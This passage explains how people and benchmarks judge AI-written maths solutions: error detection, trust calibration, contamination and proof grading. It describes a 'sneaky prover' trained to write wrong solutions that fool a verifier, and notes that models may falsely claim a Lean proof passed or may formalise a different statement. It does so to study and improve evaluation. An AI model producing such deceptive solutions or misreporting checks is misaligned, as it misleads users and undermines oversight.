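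These students had some expertise, since all of them had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or electricity and magnetism. The solutions were also short, and the students knew that their task was to judge them. Students who detected fewer errors tended to use AI more often (a correlation of −0.36). Frequent use may make people less careful, or students who struggle with physics may use AI more. With 38 students and four solutions, the study was too small to show which explanation is right.

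Learners do worse when nobody points them to a particular solution to check. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied people learning science and technical subjects online with a chatbot that made factual errors. Most participants struggled to detect the errors, even though they had reading materials and the internet. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work, which found that learners miss errors because they trust the chatbot too much, have too much to take in, and prioritise quick results.

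There is less evidence from mathematics itself. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of maths tutoring in which learners rated a model's feedback as less useful when it contained more errors. The learners evidently noticed that something was wrong, but the lower ratings don't show that they could tell which pieces of feedback to reject.

In the most direct test, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve grade-school word problems, rewarding it only for correct answers, and gave human evaluators 45 seconds to judge each solution (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, often solved a problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. Evaluators made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones, according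 to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Forty-five seconds is very little time to check a solution, but many chatbot users probably spend no longer.

### Training solutions to be easier to check

Kirchner and colleagues also tried to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. Their first requirement, completeness, is that the model's solutions are correct and the checker accepts them. Their second, soundness, is that the checker rejects every incorrect solution, even one written to fool it. If the model only becomes more persuasive, soundness is harder to achieve, because its wrong solutions become more persuasive too.

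The training works in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. A model trained with about a thousand times as much computing power, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
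3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, so that tricks from earlier rounds stop working.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how the sneaky prover's errors changed between rounds. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. After three rounds, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. A reader who checked this multiplication with a calculator would find nothing wrong, because the error is in multiplying Aliya's age by five instead of three.

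By the end of training, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as they judged the original model's solutions, and the prover solved more problems than it had at the start. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as that of a model rewarded for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the prover and 80% for the model rewarded only for correctness.

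A less accurate model can still be the better choice for a reader who has to decide which solutions to trust. Suppose the reader accepts 95% of correct solutions from both models, but accepts 70% of wrong ones from the 80% model and only 20% from the 60% model, whose solutions are easier to check. These acceptance rates are again invented. An accepted solution is then correct 84% of the time with the 80% model and 88% of the time with the 60% model. However, the reader ends up with fewer correct solutions from the 60% model, 57 out of 100 instead of 76.

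Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping its answer. In their test on grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right on its own and 56.9% with the translator, while a model trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check. They suggest that the earlier method may have lost accuracy partly because the model had no room to reason before writing its proof. Current models usually have that room, so they could lose less accuracy.

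### Why a good record on routine questions misleads

People also judge a solution by how well the model has done before. But users can usually check an answer only when they could have solved the problem themselves, and those problems tend to be routine. Suppose a user checks thirty such answers and finds them all correct. If the model got 10% of such problems wrong, it would get all thirty right only about 4% of the time. The user can reasonably conclude that the error rate is below 10%, but only for similar problems.

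Chatbots may be much less reliable on unfamiliar problems. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, said that the arguments she got from chatbots in 2025 tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong on cutting-edge ones. Every model she asked wrongly assumed that a fact about ordinary categories also holds for a more general kind that she studies. Specialists know that it doesn't, but a user who had seen only the correct arguments on standard topics would have had no reason to suspect the mistake.

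In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied people's trust in ChatGPT using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, and its success was unrelated to how difficult people found them. The researchers asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve particular problems and 222 others to predict whether a randomly chosen person would.

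The predictions fell for both as problems got harder, but about half as fast for ChatGPT. People expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, which does not fit the simple account that users who fully trust it on easy problems trust it just as much on hard ones.

Participants predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a hard problem, then revised the prediction after seeing whether it had solved another one. A success raised their expectations more when the solved problem was hard. People seem to treat success on a hard problem as evidence of general ability, so a report of an olympiad gold medal might increase trust more than many correct answers to homework questions.

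In a second experiment, 117 participants chose between people and an AI system for two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best decision was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. Participants made sixty choices and saw the result of each, then made a final choice for both sets.

When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants chose it for both the easy and the hard problems. When it was presented as a "black box", only 15% did. Some participants had apparently concluded from the AI's advantage on hard problems that it must also be better on easy ones. Users who trust an AI on hard problems because it does well on easy ones make the same mistake of assuming that one overall level of ability governs both.

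Dreyfuss and Raux told their participants whether each answer was correct, so their experiments don't test whether a run of correct easy answers leads people to accept a wrong solution to a hard problem. Their findings make this plausible, but someone would have to test it with written solutions.

Users can also miss errors on easy problems. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that tasks that are easy for people are generally easy for models too, but that at every level of difficulty models made some errors and people could not reliably spot them. Wout Schellaert concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that supervision by users is not the solution. The models they studied are now old, but even if errors have become rare, a user who has stopped checking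 after a run of correct answers will miss the next error.

### Checks that need no expertise

A reader who can't follow a solution can still test it. Suppose the reader in the first example uses a check that catches half of the wrong solutions they had accepted and never rejects a right one. They would keep 57 right solutions and 14 wrong ones, so 80% of the solutions they accept would be right, up from 67%. How close a real check comes to this depends on the problem.

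Checking the arithmetic with a calculator is easy but often misses the main error. The Hechinger Report describes a school trial in which an older version of ChatGPT solved about half of the maths problems correctly. It used the wrong method 42% of the time and made calculation errors 8% of the time.

Substituting the answer back into the problem works better, because it doesn't depend on the method. For example, squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x gives x² = x + 6, which has the solutions 3 and −2. In the original equation, 3 works because √9 = 3, but −2 fails because √4 is 2, not −2. The check also works for some research results, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

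Substituting answers back into an equation can't show that the list of answers is complete. A solver who divides both sides of x² = 5x by x gets x = 5, which passes the check, but misses the solution x = 0. Similarly, a reader can confirm that a proposed timetable has no clashes without learning whether a shorter one exists.

A reader can test a claim about all cases by trying small ones. For example, someone might argue that people at a round table can always wear hats of two colours so that no two neighbours match, but this fails with three people. A few successes prove very little, though, because a pattern can hold for many cases before it fails. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but not for n = 40. Similarly, in Wen and colleagues' experiment, wrong programs often passed the simple tests that people tend to write.

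A reader can also ask the model to disprove the statement. This works best in a fresh session that includes only the statement, because models tend to accept what is already in a conversation. If the model finds a counterexample, the reader may be able to check it by substitution. If one session produces a proof and another a disproof, at least one is wrong, and the reader knows not to rely on either yet. If the model finds no counterexample, that is only weak evidence that the statement is true and no evidence that the proof is valid, since a true statement can have an invalid proof.

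Comparing several independent attempts is most useful when they disagree, because if a problem has only one answer, two different answers can't both be right. Agreement is less reliable, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 20 mechanics questions a hundred times each, asking only for the letter of the answer. On 13 questions, all hundred answers were the same, but on two of those they were all wrong, so unanimous answers were right 85% of the time, compared with 76% for all answers. Asking models from different developers may help, though they can also share a mistake, as Riehl's experience shows. Comparing proofs requires more skill, because two attempts can reach the same conclusion by different invalid arguments.

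The strongest check is a formal proof. Tao says that requiring models to write in a formally verified language would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but incorrect proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, imagines a back-and-forth in which the proof checker Lean would report errors and the model would try to correct them. Riehl notes that a mathematician would then need to understand only the terms in the theorem's statement and could leave checking the argument to the program.

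Checking a formal proof in Lean is still a lot to ask of a non-expert. Readers have to run the code themselves, since a model can claim that it passed when it didn't. Many requests will also produce no formal proof. Even GPT-5.5 failed to prove most of the results in ArXivLean.

Lean can also accept a proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a reader asks for a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but the model writes the Lean statement for every positive even number less than 2. No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true and Lean accepts the proof. A reader who can't read the Lean statement would see that the proof passed, but not that it proves something different from what they asked.

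## Choosing problems that reveal a lack of insight

Test designers can judge a model's work better than most readers because they choose the problems and know the answers in advance. They still have to find out why a model failed. A model that gets an insight problem wrong may have missed the key idea, made a slip after finding it, or misinterpreted the problem. It is also possible that the model's answer is right and the official one is wrong. A correct answer doesn't establish insight either, since the model may have reproduced a solution from its training data.

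| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The model remembered the solution | Use problems it can't have seen |
| The model made a slip | Repeat the problem, and compare it with a routine problem of the same length |
| The model misread the statement | Reword the problem, and ask separately about the condition that matters |
| The problem or the official answer is faulty | Have people solve the problem without seeing the official answer |
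| The model lacked the idea | Supply the idea and see whether the model then succeeds |

A designer who suspects that a model has misread the Monty Hall problem with transparent doors can ask it, in a fresh session, whether the player can see the car. A model that answers yes but still recommends switching can understand the condition but has failed to use it.

The testing software can also cause failures. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes several cases from the MathArena platform. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 25% on a set of programming-heavy problems when it was limited to 20 tool calls, and its score doubled when the MathArena team raised the limit to 200. Gemini 3 Flash did worse when the prompt included the words "think step by step", because it stopped reasoning too early. Claude Opus 4.6 kept running out of tokens until the team switched on a setting that its developer had marked as outdated.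 A tester who accepted the first scores could easily have concluded that the models lacked ability. The team now tries to reproduce a developer's published results before it releases its own.

### Problems the model has not seen

Annual competitions supply new problems that no existing model can have trained on. *MathArena* (2025) used them to test whether earlier exposure had inflated models' scores on the 2024 AIME. It compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human contestants' results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. For example, if reaching the top tenth of contestants took 60% in 2025 and 65% in 2024, a model that scored 60% in 2025 should have scored about 65% in 2024.

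Most models beat this prediction by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-32B-Preview beat it by nearly 60%. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. If the models had just been better at older problems, the discrepancy should have appeared on both contests, so contamination is the most likely explanation. Contamination doesn't require training on the 2024 problems. A developer who tries several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best AIME score has also fitted the model to the exam.

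New competition problems can still resemble old ones. The MathArena team searched the web and found problems similar to eight of the 30 in AIME 2025 and one in HMMT 2025. Most were easy, so they hardly affected the results. Contests with few problems also give imprecise scores. On 30 problems, a model with a true success rate of 80% can score from about 66% to 94% by chance.

A new problem can still be routine, so novelty alone doesn't make it a test of insight. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, by someone who has helped select problems for contests with numerical answers, argues that the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to a person who has seen enough similar ones. The hard part, according to the post, is doing the calculation correctly in about twelve minutes.

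Private sets keep the problems off the web. FrontierMath has 338 problems, of which only twelve are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. But OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Outsiders can't check what a developer does with such access, and they can't look for mistakes in problems they can't see. Writing new problems is also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, another collection of very hard questions, needed a $500,000 prize fund to attract contributions, according to *MathArena*.

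Generated variants, such as those of Hong and colleagues, are easy to produce and practically unlimited in number. A model can't solve them by recalling an answer, but it can still apply a remembered method. That is fine in a test of routine skill but defeats the purpose of a test of insight. For example, proving that dominoes can't cover a 12 × 12 chessboard without two opposite corners takes the same colouring argument as the standard board.

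Problems from new papers are better suited to testing insight, because their results were unknown until recently. For ArXivMath, the MathArena team starts with about 200 candidate questions a month and keeps about 30. A language model adds assumptions missing from the abstract and removes papers by authors with no other publications in the area, because those papers are more likely to contain errors. The models being tested can't use web search, because they could find the paper.

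The team also drops papers that acknowledge the use of AI. If a model helped to find a result, the model under test may already have worked on the problem. But this rule excludes a growing share of new papers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The rule also misses papers that used AI without mentioning it. And a theorem can be new because nobody had needed it before, so known methods may be enough to prove it.

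### Telling a slip from a missing idea

The simplest way to detect slips is to give a model the same problem several times. Epoch AI sorted competition problems by difficulty on a ten-point scale and found that GPT-5 scored 69% at level 6. But it solved each of those problems at least once in four attempts, so Epoch AI attributes the other 31% to a lack of reliability. Unless some of the answers were lucky guesses, GPT-5 could find the necessary ideas.

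When a model fails a problem four times in a row, it may lack the idea, but it may also misread the problem the same way each time or be weak at one of the calculations. To tell these causes apart, a designer can write two versions of the problem that need the same techniques and about the same number of steps, but give the method in only one.

Take a 10 × 10 board and 25 straight tiles, each covering four squares in a row. Can the tiles cover the board? This is the open version. The guided version adds a sentence: "Divide the board into 2 × 2 blocks, colour the blocks alternately black and white, and count the squares of each colour." The rest of the solution is the same in both:

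1. Along any row or column, the colours come in pairs, so four squares in a row always include two black and two white ones.
2. Twenty-five tiles would therefore cover 50 squares of each colour.
3. The board has 25 blocks, 13 of one colour and 12 of the other. That makes 52 squares of one colour and 48 of the other, so the tiles can't cover it.

If a model solves only the guided version, it can count the squares and draw the conclusion, so it probably lacked the idea of colouring them. If it fails both versions, its difficulty is at least partly something else. If it solves both, it shows no sign of lacking insight here, but it may already know the problem, which has circulated for years. A real test would need a problem whose solution depends on an unpublished idea.

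The guided version has one more sentence than the open one, and the extra sentence may help simply by making the model reason longer. A third version can control for this by replacing the hint with a true but useless remark, such as that the board has 100 squares and each tile covers four. Each version needs its own session, because otherwise the model could use the hint when answering the other versions.

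### Counting matched pairs

A designer who has results for many pairs needs to know whether the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Suppose a model attempts 100 known problems and an altered version of each, once per version, with these results:

| | Altered version solved | Altered version failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 70 | 12 |
| Original failed | 3 | 15 |

The model solves 82 originals and 73 altered versions, a gap of nine percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 15 of 100 pairs in which the model solves only one version. It solves only the original in 12 of those pairs and only the altered version in 3.

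If the alteration made no difference, each of those 15 pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is

2 × [C(15, 0) + C(15, 1) + C(15, 2) + C(15, 3)] / 2¹⁵ = 2 × 576 / 32,768 ≈ 0.035.

This is the exact two-sided p-value of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 28 such experiments. The approximate 95% range for the size of the gap is 2 to 16 points.

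Ignoring the pairs wastes information. A test that treated the results as 82 out of 100 and 73 out of 100 on unrelated problems would give a p-value of about 0.13, because it would count differences in difficulty between problems as noise, which pairing removes. The totals also don't determine the paired result. If 24 pairs had favoured one version and 15 the other, the totals would still be 82 and 73, but the p-value would be about 0.20. Reports should therefore give the number of pairs that favoured each version. Hong and colleagues report how often a model solved the original and failed nearly all of its variants, but not how often the opposite happened, so it is hard to tell how many of these cases are due to chance.

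The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. A hundred pairs made from ten templates contain much less information than a hundred separate ones, and four attempts at one pair should not be counted as four pairs. The calculation also assumes one planned comparison. If a researcher tests nine models, none of which has a real gap, the chance that at least one reaches p = 0.035 is as high as 27%.

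A hundred pairs are rather few to reliably detect a gap of this size. If the experiment is repeated, 15 pairs differ again and the true split is 80 to 20, the result will be significant at the 5% level only about 65% of the time. With 200 pairs, 30 of which differ, this rises to about 94%.

A low p-value also doesn't show what caused the gap between scores on the original and altered problems. The altered versions may have been harder to calculate or less clearly worded. Even a fair comparison of the two measures how strongly the model favors a familiar solution. To measure the effect of a missing idea, the designer has to compare open versions of the problems with guided versions that supply the idea.

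### ALPS: problems without a known routine method

All these controls rely on the designer to judge whether a problem needs insight. Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026), in *ALPS*, tried to replace that judgement with a certificate and a computer test. Their problems are about magmas, a very simple kind of algebraic structure. A magma is a set with one operation, written ⋄, that combines any two elements into an element of the set. A law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. A magma that obeys a law is called a model of that law, a use of "model" unrelated to language models.

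A magma with a single element obeys every law, because every expression in it has the same value. For each law in ALPS, the solver has to either construct a larger magma that obeys it or prove that none exists by showing that the law forces all elements to be equal.

If a larger finite magma obeyed the law, a computer could find it by trying ever larger operation tables. Xie and colleagues therefore admit a law only with a proof that no such finite magma exists. One of their laws is

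x = y ⋄ (x ⋄ (Z ⋄ y)), where Z stands for (w ⋄ y) ⋄ ((y ⋄ z) ⋄ (y ⋄ x)).

The proof works as follows:

1. Call the part in the outer brackets S. It contains every x on the right-hand side, and the law then reads x = y ⋄ S.
2. Anyone who knows S and y can therefore recover x. With the other variables fixed, different values of x must give different values of S.
3. In a finite set, a rule that sends different elements to different elements must reach every element. Infinite sets can break this principle. Doubling sends different whole numbers to different whole numbers, but never reaches an odd one.
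4. An automated prover, a program that derives logical consequences, receives the law together with the statement that S reaches every element. If it can derive that all elements are equal, every finite magma that obeys the law has only one element.

So either every magma that obeys the law has only one element, or some infinite magma obeys it. Laws of the second type are called Austin laws.

Xie and colleagues generated new candidates by making known Austin laws longer. Of 10,474 candidates, they discarded 1,085 that had larger finite models and 1,906 for which they could not obtain the proof. Using provers on the remaining 7,483, they found that 3,080 force all elements to be equal and 262 are Austin laws. The provers left the other 4,141 undecided.

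### The two checks

Nobody can write down the full table of an infinite magma, so the solver submits a short list of equations that describe it. An automated prover then makes two checks:

- The equations must imply the law, so that every magma that obeys them also obeys the law.
- The equations must allow two different elements. The prover adds the assumption that a and b differ and derives everything that follows. If it runs out of new consequences without reaching a contradiction, a magma with at least two elements exists.

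Together with the proof about finite magmas, passing both checks shows that an infinite magma obeys the law. Satisfying just one of them is easy. For the law above, OpenAI's o4-mini submitted two equations:

y ⋄ (x ⋄ y) = x and x ⋄ (z ⋄ y) = x ⋄ y.

The equations imply the law. The second shortens x ⋄ (Z ⋄ y) to x ⋄ y, whatever Z is, and the first turns y ⋄ (x ⋄ y) into x. But they also make all elements equal, so the submission fails the second check. For any element t, the first equation gives t = y ⋄ (t ⋄ y), and the second turns the right-hand side into y ⋄ y, which is the same for every t.

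For laws that force all elements to be equal, the solver writes a chain of expressions from a to b in which the law justifies each step. The software fills in small gaps, turns the chain into a Lean proof and has Lean check it.

### Results for three older models

Xie and colleagues tested only o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. The benchmark appeared in August 2026, but all three models date from spring 2025, so the results don't measure how current models perform. Each model could submit up to three answers per law and saw the verdict after each.

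The easier set had 63 laws that force all elements to be equal, most of which can be proved in only three steps. o3 proved four in its first pass and two more when it retried laws it had not solved. When the prompt included some intermediate results, o3 proved nine in the first pass, but it proved only one of those nine again in a repeat run. The other two models proved none.

These failures reveal little about insight. A simple program that rewrites from both ends until the expressions meet solved all 63 laws in under five seconds, so these problems are routine for anyone who can run such a program. The models couldn't run one, but their chains mostly failed because they included steps the law did not justify, which is an error in applying a rule.

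The harder set was a sample of 25 laws that no prover had decided. No model proved that any of them forces all elements to be equal, and none submitted equations that passed both checks. The table classifies each model's last submission for each law.

| | Implies the law but makes all elements equal | Allows different elements but doesn't imply the law | Fails both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 23 | 2 | 0 |
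| o4-mini | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 11 | 4 |

A score of zero on these 25 laws is hard to interpret, because nobody knows which of them are Austin laws. If a law forces all elements to be equal, no submission can pass both checks. When Xie and colleagues ran more provers on the 4,141 undecided laws, they settled 114, of which 110 forced equality and only four were Austin laws. The remaining laws may not split in the same proportion, but many of the 25 could also force equality, which would leave nothing to construct. The 262 known Austin laws would have been a useful comparison, since a construction exists for each.

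### Does resisting a prover mean needing insight?

Xie and colleagues argue that the undecided laws need creativity because standard methods fail on them. They ran eight configurations of three leading provers, and raising the time limit from 30 seconds to ten minutes settled only 23 more laws and produced no new constructions. They conclude that the obstacle is a lack of methods, which more computing power would not fix. This conclusion is more plausible because no general procedure can decide every question of this kind.

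But whether a problem is routine depends on the solver. The cut chessboard, for example, is hard for resolution provers but easy for matching algorithms. The eight configurations don't cover every method, and all four constructions in this last run came from just one of them. Without it, Xie and colleagues would have counted those four laws as undecided too, and a ninth configuration might settle others.

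A prover can also fail to settle a law because the proof is long, which is a different obstacle from a missing idea. With the extra time, the provers settled 23 more laws, all of the type that forces equality, and they settled some at each increase in the time limit. The same programs would probably find proofs for some of the remaining laws if they had an hour or a week.

Xie and colleagues offer evidence that a solver could not learn one construction and reuse it. They checked each magma they had built against all 262 Austin laws, and a typical magma satisfied only the law it was built for. The constructions therefore differ, but they may not each require a new idea, because provers built all 262 with the same general technique, in a median time of 0.1 seconds.

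ALPS protects strongly against remembered answers, since the generator can produce new laws after a model's release and a program checks every solution. When provers fail to solve a problem within a time limit, this shows that the problem is not routine for those provers within that limit. A designer who wants to claim that the problem needs insight should also show that a short solution exists.

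### Problems chosen because models fail them

To find hard problems, benchmark designers often keep the ones that current models get wrong. For its Apex benchmark, the MathArena team collected difficult problems from 2025 competitions and gave them to Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5, four times each. The 12 problems that no model solved became Apex. Another 48, on which at least one attempt failed, formed the Apex Shortlist.

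The four models initially scored zero on Apex because the team chose only problems that all of them had failed. This score overstates their weakness. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of solving a certain kind of problem. The probability that all 16 attempts at one fail is 0.8¹⁶, or about 2.8%. In a pool of 500 such problems, about 14 would pass the filter by bad luck, and each model would solve about a fifth of those on another attempt.

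The selection also distorts comparisons. A model that wasn't used to select the problems may fail on different ones, so it can score higher than the four that were without being any better. A set of only the problems that models failed leaves out all the hard problems they solved, so it can't show how often they lack an idea. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best score on Apex had risen to 80% by spring 2026. Some of that rise may come from contamination, since the problems were public in 2025.

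*MATH-Beyond* (2025) uses a stricter filter. It keeps high-school competition problems that popular base models are unlikely to solve even in 1,024 attempts, and concludes that progress on them requires a model to go beyond its base model's abilities. But a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts on average has about a 36% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,024 attempts. Training that made such rare successes more common would raise the score without giving the model a new ability.

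The designer can avoid the bias by choosing problems with a rule that doesn't involve models, such as taking every problem from a given contest. A designer who uses models to select problems should leave those models out of the comparison, or at least run them again, and should report how many candidates the filter removed.

### Faulty problems

Selecting problems that models fail also selects flawed problems. If the official answer is wrong, a model can get credit only by making the same error. Late in the selection for Apex, the team rechecked the 24 remaining problems and removed half because flaws made them unsolvable.

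A small share of faulty problems in the original pool is enough to produce this effect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are faulty and another 20 are sound but too hard for every model. Only 2% of the pool is faulty, but a filter that keeps the problems no model solves will return 40 problems, half of them faulty.

Such mistakes occur even in secret problems written by experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest, reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed much the same, as one would expect if the errors had lowered all strong models' scores about equally. The errors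 would then have affected conclusions about how far models were from mastering the problems much more than conclusions about which model was best.

As models improve, faulty problems make up a growing share of their failures. On a test with 90 sound problems and ten faulty ones, a model that solves half of the sound problems fails on 45 of them and on the ten faulty ones. A model that solves 90% of the sound problems fails on nine of them and on the ten faulty ones. A researcher looking for missing insight in the better model's failures would mostly be studying errors in the test.

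Designers should recheck the problems that strong models fail, especially when several of them agree on a different answer. They should also recheck a random sample of the solved problems, because if they check only the failed ones, corrections can raise scores but almost never lower them.

### A specimen test plan

The plan below tests one model against these alternative explanations. The numbers are suggestions, and a designer who expects smaller effects will need larger numbers.

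| Items | Number | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| New insight problems, open version | 60 | Whether the model finds the idea |
| The same problems with a useless remark | 60 | Whether an extra sentence makes a difference |
| The same problems with the idea supplied | 60 | Whether the model can carry out the solution |
| Known problems and altered versions | 200 pairs | Whether a familiar solution displaces the right one |
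| Research statements, half true and half false | 100 | Whether the model claims to prove false statements |

The test has 680 items, which gives 2,720 solutions with four attempts at each. The 60 insight problems take the most work because mathematicians have to write them for the test. The altered problems take less work, and 200 pairs are usually enough to detect a gap of about nine points. The false statements can come from new abstracts, as in BrokenArXiv, with an equal number of true ones so that a model can't do well by rejecting everything.

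Each insight problem goes through the same preparation:

1. The author supplies a solution of at most one page and states the key idea in one sentence.
2. Two mathematicians try the problem without seeing the solution. The designer drops it if neither can solve it, and corrects or drops it if they find a fault.
3. A programmer spends a fixed amount of time on it with standard solvers and exhaustive search. If these methods work, the problem is routine for a model that can run code, and the designer drops it.
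4. Someone searches the literature for the same idea in a similar problem.
5. The designer fixes the list before the model under test sees any of it, and keeps every problem afterwards unless someone proves that it is faulty.

About 20 of the 60 problems should ask for an object that a program can check, such as an arrangement with certain properties. The model can then attempt each one a hundred times without anyone reading the answers, which helps to show how far search can make up for missing insight.

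Suppose that, on its first attempts, the model solves 20 of the 60 open versions, 21 with the useless remark and 46 with the idea supplied. If it solved 27 problems only with the idea and two only with the useless remark, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference (p < 0.0001), and missing ideas probably account for many of the failures. If it solved only 24 with the idea supplied, most of its failures would have other causes, and the designer should check the solutions for slips and misreadings. If it solved 55 of the open versions, the problems would be too easy to reveal a lack of insight in that model. The designer would then need a harder set, which should not be built from the five problems the model missed.

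## Grading proofs and reporting reliability

The conclusions of such a test depend on how well a person or program grades its 2,720 solutions. The four usual grading methods differ in which errors they catch and how much they cost.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Wrong results | Invalid reasoning behind a correct result | Almost nothing |
| Expert with a marking scheme | Most false steps, gaps and changed problems | Some subtle errors | Up to an hour or more of skilled work per proof |
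| Model judge | Many of the errors an expert would catch | Polished but invalid arguments, more with some judges than others | One or more model runs per proof |
| Formal checker | Every invalid step in the formal proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended one | Little to run, but a lot of work to write the formal proof |

### Final answers and expert graders

A program can compare thousands of final answers with the official ones in seconds, so this method suits routine problems and experiments with many attempts. But a lucky guess scores the same as a proof, and many of o3's correct answers in the Open Proof Corpus lacked a valid proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scores 97% on both the AIME and HMMT, so these short-answer school competitions no longer separate the best models.

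Experts usually grade with a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points. For the cut chessboard, a seven-point scheme might give three points for colouring the squares and observing that every domino covers one of each colour, two for showing that the missing corners have the same colour, and two for comparing the totals. A scheme helps different graders give similar scores to incomplete solutions. But a grader who followed this one literally would give zero to Winograd's proof with odd and even numbers, which is valid but never mentions colour.

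*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with 48 experts, who graded more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for university-level problems. The researchers told the experts to give full credit to any complete proof, even if its approach differed from the reference solution. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled disagreements. The work took over 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof. At that rate, grading 2,720 proofs would take one person about a year of full-time work.

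Experts also make mistakes. The judges in the Open Proof Corpus had an estimated error rate of 5%. A second expert may miss the same errors, because an error that is hard for one expert to see is often hard for another.

Research papers can take far longer to grade than exam solutions, especially when models write them. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans" and needs serious rewriting.

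Graders may also be stricter or more lenient if they know that a model wrote a solution. The MathArena team avoided this at the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer competition for undergraduates by having the official jury grade a model's solutions without knowing their origin.

### Model judges

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so many researchers use language models to grade proofs. Results from the 2026 US olympiad show how much the choice of judge matters. The MathArena team combined three model judges into a jury, and people then reviewed every solution. The table compares the final scores with those from the jury and from each judge alone.

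| Graded by | GPT-5.4's solutions | Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions | Claude Opus 4.6's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |
| Jury of all three | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| Jury, then human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |

All three judges were accurate on GPT-5.4's solutions, but nearly all of these were correct, so even a judge that accepted everything would have done well. The judges' accuracy differed on Claude's solutions, which contained many more errors. GPT-5.4 gave them the same score as the human reviewers, while Gemini's score was 19 percentage points higher. The percentages are consistent with a total of 168 points (four attempts at six problems worth seven points each), which would mean Gemini gave Claude 111 points and the human reviewers gave it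 79.

With Gemini as the only judge, the three models would have ranked in the same order, but GPT-5.4's lead over Claude would have been 29 points instead of 48. Two models with closer scores could easily have been ranked in the wrong order.

Model judges have a known bias toward their own solutions. Claude and Gemini each gave their own solutions 11 or 12 points too many. But Gemini overscored Claude's solutions by even more, so a general failure to notice errors explains its scores better than self-preference does.

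The jury did better than two of its three members. Its score for Claude's solutions was 46.4%, which is lower than any single judge's score and below their average of 57.3%. This suggests that the jury tends to follow the verdict of the judge that finds an error. This works well if the errors are real, but a judge that often rejects valid proofs would lower the jury's scores.

The close match between the jury's grades and the final scores is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers started from the jury's grades and people tend to leave a grade alone unless they find a clear reason to change it. Having experts grade the solutions without seeing the jury's scores would be a better test.

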